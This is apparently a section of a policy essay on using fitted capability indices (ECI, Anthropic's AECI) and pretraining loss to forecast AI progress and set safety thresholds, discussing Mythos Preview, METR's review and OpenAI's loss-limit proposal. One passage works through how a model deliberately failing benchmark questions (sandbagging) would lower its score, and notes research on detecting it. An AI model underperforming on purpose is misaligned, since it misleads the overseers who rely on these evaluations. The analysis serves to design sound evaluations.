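Few people have tested IRT-based forecasts against later results. Ho and colleagues did so for one date, extending the ECI trend as of September 2024, and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's results. They chose that date as a hard case because reasoning models were just arriving, so the small miss is encouraging.

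Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves is a broader test of the same kind, but it benefits from hindsight. It used index values from 2026, which later benchmarks had helped determine even for old models. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have seen different values and couldn't have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because none had been released.

Newer figures allow a rough check of the paper's forecast. Its gain of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points, which would take the index from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to 166 in late October 2026. GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by November at the latest, so the linear forecast held up well for more than a year. The conversion to hours also held up well, even though the formula came from models with horizons of a few hours at most. It gives a horizon of about 36 hours for an ECI of 166, while Kinniment and colleagues report 27 hours for the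 best public models. Epoch has refitted the index and METR has changed its tasks since then, so part of this agreement may be luck.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used Anthropic's index to predict 50% time horizons before METR had results: 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7 and 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR added Mythos Preview to its list in May 2026 with the warning about measurements above 16 hours, so the 50% forecast was beyond what METR's tasks could reliably measure. The author had expected this because METR's longest task took people 30 hours, and had also predicted 80% horizons of 2.6 and 5.5 hours, which the tasks could measure.

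Forecasts by people who know the trend are a useful comparison. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra judged the forecasts for software much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The 27 hours reported in November is close to the original median, but the new tasks may give lower horizons than the old ones, so the March judgment could still be right.

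The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has not yet back-tested its crossing dates but lists this as future work. A fair test would fit the model using only the scores and benchmarks available on some past date, then compare the crossing dates it predicts with what happened. Epoch AI could make this much easier by keeping a dated copy of the ECI from every refit.

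## Setting capability thresholds on a fitted scale

A forecast that is off by three months does little harm. A capability threshold is different because someone has to decide at a specific time whether a model has crossed it, and a release or a training run may depend on that decision. Many of the thresholds AI developers have adopted describe people and what they can do, without giving a number.

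### Thresholds written as people

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains the threshold for automated research in version 3.1 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches the threshold if it can substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if automating AI research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Other thresholds refer to the people using the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is among the capabilities that developers' frameworks name in advance.

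Thresholds worded this way describe the feared capability directly, so their meaning doesn't change when a rating scale does. Evaluators can partly test the weapons threshold. The Forum describes a trial in which novices work through a simulation of the main steps, with and without the model, and the evaluator compares their success rates. An equivalent trial for the research staff threshold is impractical because it would require replacing a company's research staff with the model, so evaluators use smaller tests with human reference points.

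The Mythos Preview card uses two kinds of lines based on human performance. On a biological design task, Anthropic drew one line at the 75th percentile of a group of human specialists and another at the group's best performance. The model's average was above the first line but below the second. For AI research, Anthropic expressed the lines in hours of expert work. For instance, making one program run 300 times faster counted as 40 hours of work, and the model made it run 399 times faster. The model passed the 40-hour line on two of the three tasks that had one. Earlier models had already passed most of the lines, and Anthropic no longer counts these tests as evidence that a model falls short of the capability threshold. Passing a 40-hour line on a well-defined task evidently doesn't mean that a model can do a week of a researcher's job.

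### The slope ratio of Mythos Preview

"Doubling the pace" sounds numerical, but it needs a unit of progress. Anthropic took one from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its internal version, the AECI, applies the same kind of fit to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. The company then draws two straight lines through the scores of its best models over time, one on each side of a chosen breakpoint, and calculates

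slope ratio = points per year after the break / points per year before it

A ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models served as the breakpoint. The pace went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

The higher figure depends largely on a single measurement. The later line covers only two months, from the release of Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 to that of Mythos Preview on 7 April. A one-point error in Mythos Preview's score would change the slope of a line that short by about 6 points a year, and the ratio by about 0.4. A three-point error would change the ratio by more than 1.

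The distance from the old trend is a steadier measure. In its later card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line that rises by 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was 1.0 point above the same line, which is within the margin of error. A single large jump would explain these results as well as a lasting change of pace.

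Anthropic acknowledged that the scores are uncertain. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few were useful for estimating its position. The company refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. It also repeated the fit for each earlier release, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. It considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty.

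In the decision itself, the slope ratio could only be used to rule out AI having doubled the pace of progress, which it would have done if overall progress had not sped up. Progress had sped up, so Anthropic needed other grounds for concluding that AI was not responsible. The researchers behind the identifiable advances said in interviews that AI had not helped them much. Any help must have come from earlier models, because the ratio describes the work that went into building Mythos Preview. Several major discoveries attributed to the model in early reports also turned out, on inspection, to be smaller than reported.

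Another of Anthropic's arguments depends on how much faster research progresses when staff become more productive, which the index doesn't measure. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly a 40-fold gain, because research also needs computing power. If the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed exponent, Anthropic's figure implies an exponent of 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds progress up by a factor of 1.3. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would speed it up by a factor of about 1.75. That implies an exponent of 0.40, so a 5.6-fold gain would be enough to reach the threshold, which is much closer to the fourfold gain that staff reported.

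Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly on the basis of daily use. Its Responsible Scaling Officer judged, from talking with employees and watching the work, that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and admitted that the basis for the conclusion is hard to show to outsiders.

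The index showed that something had changed, and people then had to find out what. That seems the right order of evidence. It also means the policy contained no slope ratio value that would have settled the question.

### METR's reading of the same index

METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks before publishing their assessment in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their finding that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio also depended on which models were included. It was 1.4 with models from all developers, and Mowshowitz notes that recent internal releases raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

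Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes. METR guessed that this was perhaps 80% of the total. If so, AI alone would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, which gives a ratio of 1.72:

| Overall slope ratio | Ratio due to AI, at 80% of the increase |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.32 |
| 1.5 | 1.40 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 |

By this calculation, a doubling due to AI requires an overall ratio of 2.25, which is within METR's interval. Cotra, who works at METR but writes here for herself, interpreted the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her reading is defensible because, although the central estimate is below a strict doubling, the policy gives doubling only as an example of dramatic acceleration. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It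 agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, and found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A slope ratio also can't show why the pace changed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) argues that the industry-wide speed-up of 2024 came from faster progress in OpenAI's models, and that progress in Anthropic's models didn't speed up similarly until late 2025. If so, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's speed-up could be the gain from training models to reason, arriving a year after OpenAI's. The lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, because counting all developers adds OpenAI's fast growth to the earlier period.

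METR had interviews and internal data that nostalgebraist lacked, though it too thought causes other than AI had probably played a part in late 2025. Most of METR's best evidence is redacted, so someone who has only the index can't tell the two explanations apart.

METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks and says the link to wider real-world capability is uncertain. That qualification is easily lost. The Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, opens by reporting that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, and mentions the kind of task only further down.

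### Loss as a limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The measurement comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss:

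loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, followed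 with an essay on 30 November calling for shared safety standards. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that neither essay provides for outside checks.

Loss has advantages for this purpose. It doesn't require ever harder benchmarks, and a developer knows it before the later training that turns a raw model into a capable one. Loss can also fall fast enough to make a limit urgent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

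Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but objected to it as the basis for a limit. His best evidence sets OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's AECI scores for the same models:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
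| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is 12 points more capable. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. In Faisal's (2026) account, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A safety limit needs an upper bound. Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

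The table is decisive against a limit on loss alone. It counts for less against Pachocki's actual proposal, which left room for other measurements.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. He predicted each model's ECI from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall, so a cap would at most halve the pace. Ivanov doubts that this result carries over to the leading companies, and the table above supports his doubt. GPT-4o and o3 came out eleven months apart with practically the same loss, but o3 scored 22 AECI points higher. That jump came from the arrival of reasoning models and may not recur, but a company under a cap would have a strong incentive to look for a similar one.

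Comparing losses between companies is harder still. Each company measures loss on its own code, so Kaplan says that outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves. Even within one company, loss depends on how the software splits text into tokens. If a text has 1,000 tokens and a loss of 0.91 per token, its total loss is 910. If the software splits the same text into 900 longer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well has a loss of 1.01 per token. This artificial change is larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart does not correct for a change of this kind between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Ivanov did apply a correction for tokenization.

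Kaplan would replace the single limit with a capability score such as the ECI, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This makes the index a candidate for setting the threshold again.

### An estimate one point below the line

Suppose a rule applies to every model with an ECI of 150 or more, and a new model's ECI is estimated at 149 with a standard error of 3. The threshold is a third of a standard error above the estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution and there is no other information about the model, there is a 37% chance that its true ECI is 150 or more.

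| Estimated ECI | Chance that the true value is at least 150 |
|---|---|
| 145 | 5% |
| 147 | 16% |
| 149 | 37% |
| 151 | 63% |
| 153 | 84% |

A regulator who wants to be 95% sure that a model is under the line therefore has to act at an estimate of about 145, five points below it. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, five points equal about four months of progress, or slightly more than one doubling of METR's time horizon. The right margin depends on which mistake is worse. If missing a dangerous model is four times as bad as holding back a harmless one, the rule should apply once the chance that the model is over the line reaches 20%, which happens at an estimate of 147.5.

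A standard error of 3 is pessimistic for well-tested models but not for new ones. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 an ECI of 147.06 with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, which implies a standard error of about 1. It gives Gemini 3 Pro 153.99 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which extends nearly twice as far above the estimate as below it. This asymmetry is expected when a model scores near-perfectly on many benchmarks, because those scores establish a minimum ability but not how far the model exceeds it. Thresholds usually concern models stronger than today's, so they tend to fall where the scale is least precise.

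Repeated testing makes this worse. A developer with five versions of a model, all with a true value of 151, could test each and release whichever scores below 150. With independent errors of 3 points, at least one version would do so 90% of the time. In practice the errors would be correlated, because all five versions would be tested on the same benchmarks. A rule still has to count every test, not just the last.

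### Refits, gaming and deliberate failure

Refitting the scale can move a model past a threshold even if the model hasn't changed. Claude Fable 5's reported score rose from 161 to 162.48, so a threshold of 162 would have covered it only after the refit. The choice of index also matters. Anthropic warns that its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. The two indices nearly agree on o1 (142.5 and 142.67), but o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's and 147.06 on Epoch's, so a threshold of 148 would cover o3 only on Anthropic's index.

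Freezing the difficulties and slopes from a fit made on a stated date solves most of this, because a new model's score then depends only on its own answers. But a frozen set of benchmarks eventually becomes too easy. Someone then has to add harder ones and link them to the old scale using models tested on both the old and new benchmarks. Whoever writes the rule should specify how to do this before anyone knows which models the change would favour.

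Developers ordinarily want high scores, but a threshold gives them a reason to want low ones. They could test the model at a lower reasoning effort or without its usual tools, or argue for benchmarks on which it does badly. Loss can be manipulated too. Ivanov points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity and can still be arbitrarily capable. A subtler change would be enough. If a model with a loss of 0.76 gave a probability of only one in a million to certain tokens that make up 1% of the test text, its loss would rise to 0.89, not far from GPT-4's, and it would be no less able at anything else. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reports that Kaplan also lists this weakness, since training choices and the test format can shift the number.

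The model might also underperform on purpose. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 per index point, and the model deliberately fails one in ten of the questions it could have answered. If it would have scored 50%, it now scores 45%, and its implied index value falls by 2 points. The loss is about 4 points if it would have scored 80%, and nearly 12 if it would have scored 95%. The same rate of deliberate failure therefore hides more ability on easy benchmarks, although a fit across many benchmarks would dilute the effect. Rivera and colleagues found that selective failure is also easier to detect than failure on everything.

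Loss could help here. If it sets a rough lower bound on capability, a model with very low loss but a mediocre index score deserves a closer look. Because the two measures have different weaknesses, a model is less likely to be misjudged by both than by either one alone.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving AI. Their criteria for a good definition also suit capability scores. The limit should still constrain companies that adjust or relabel what they do, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how it applies to a case. They would also rather restrict something harmless than miss something that speeds up progress. An index with frozen values and a stated margin does well on the criterion of expert agreement, but how well it withstands a company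 determined to get around it depends on who runs the tests. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would monitor, among other measures, how much AI research AI itself performs, which is closer to the wording of the company's threshold than any slope ratio.

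### Equal on the index, unequal at work

Even a precise, honestly obtained score may not track the ability a rule is about. For example, two models could tie on the index but average 80% and 65% when a company grades them on tasks from its own research, against the standard it expects of employees.

A limit on the index would treat these models alike, even though a company would distinguish between them when deciding which could take over some of its research. Such a result wouldn't refute the index, which averages many kinds of benchmark, but more benchmark runs wouldn't remove the discrepancy, because it isn't a measurement error. Lee's figures show a milder case among benchmarks alone, with GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the full index but behind it on the software benchmarks.

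A numerical threshold and one defined by a human role can also give different results for the same model. Mythos Preview would have crossed a threshold set just above Opus 4.6's score on Anthropic's index, but Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers.

An evaluator could combine the index with direct tests by running the trial with novices, or a test of real research work, on several models spread along the index to see where success starts to climb. That would give a reason for putting the line at 150 and not 160. It would take several models at each level, since two with the same score may do very differently in such a test. The index would then serve as an early warning that is quick to check for every new model, and crossing the line would trigger the slower test of what the model can do.

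### What to fix in advance

Before anyone tests a model against a numerical threshold, the rule should settle:

- The scale: the dated fit, its anchors and its link function, since another curve would put the same results at different distances from the line.
- The benchmarks, including enough that are harder than the line, and the procedure for replacing those that wear out.
- The models it covers, in particular whether unreleased internal models and intermediate versions count, and at what point in training the developer has to test them.
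- The test conditions: reasoning effort, tools, number of attempts, and the checks for deliberate underperformance.
- The decision rule: the largest acceptable standard error, the probability of being over the line that triggers action, and the treatment of repeated tests.
- For a limit on the pace of progress, the baseline period, the breakpoint, whose models set the old pace, and how to decide what share of any speed-up is due to AI.
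- The people who run the tests, and the outsiders who can see the results for each question.
- What happens when a model crosses the line, and what evidence, if any, can overrule the number.
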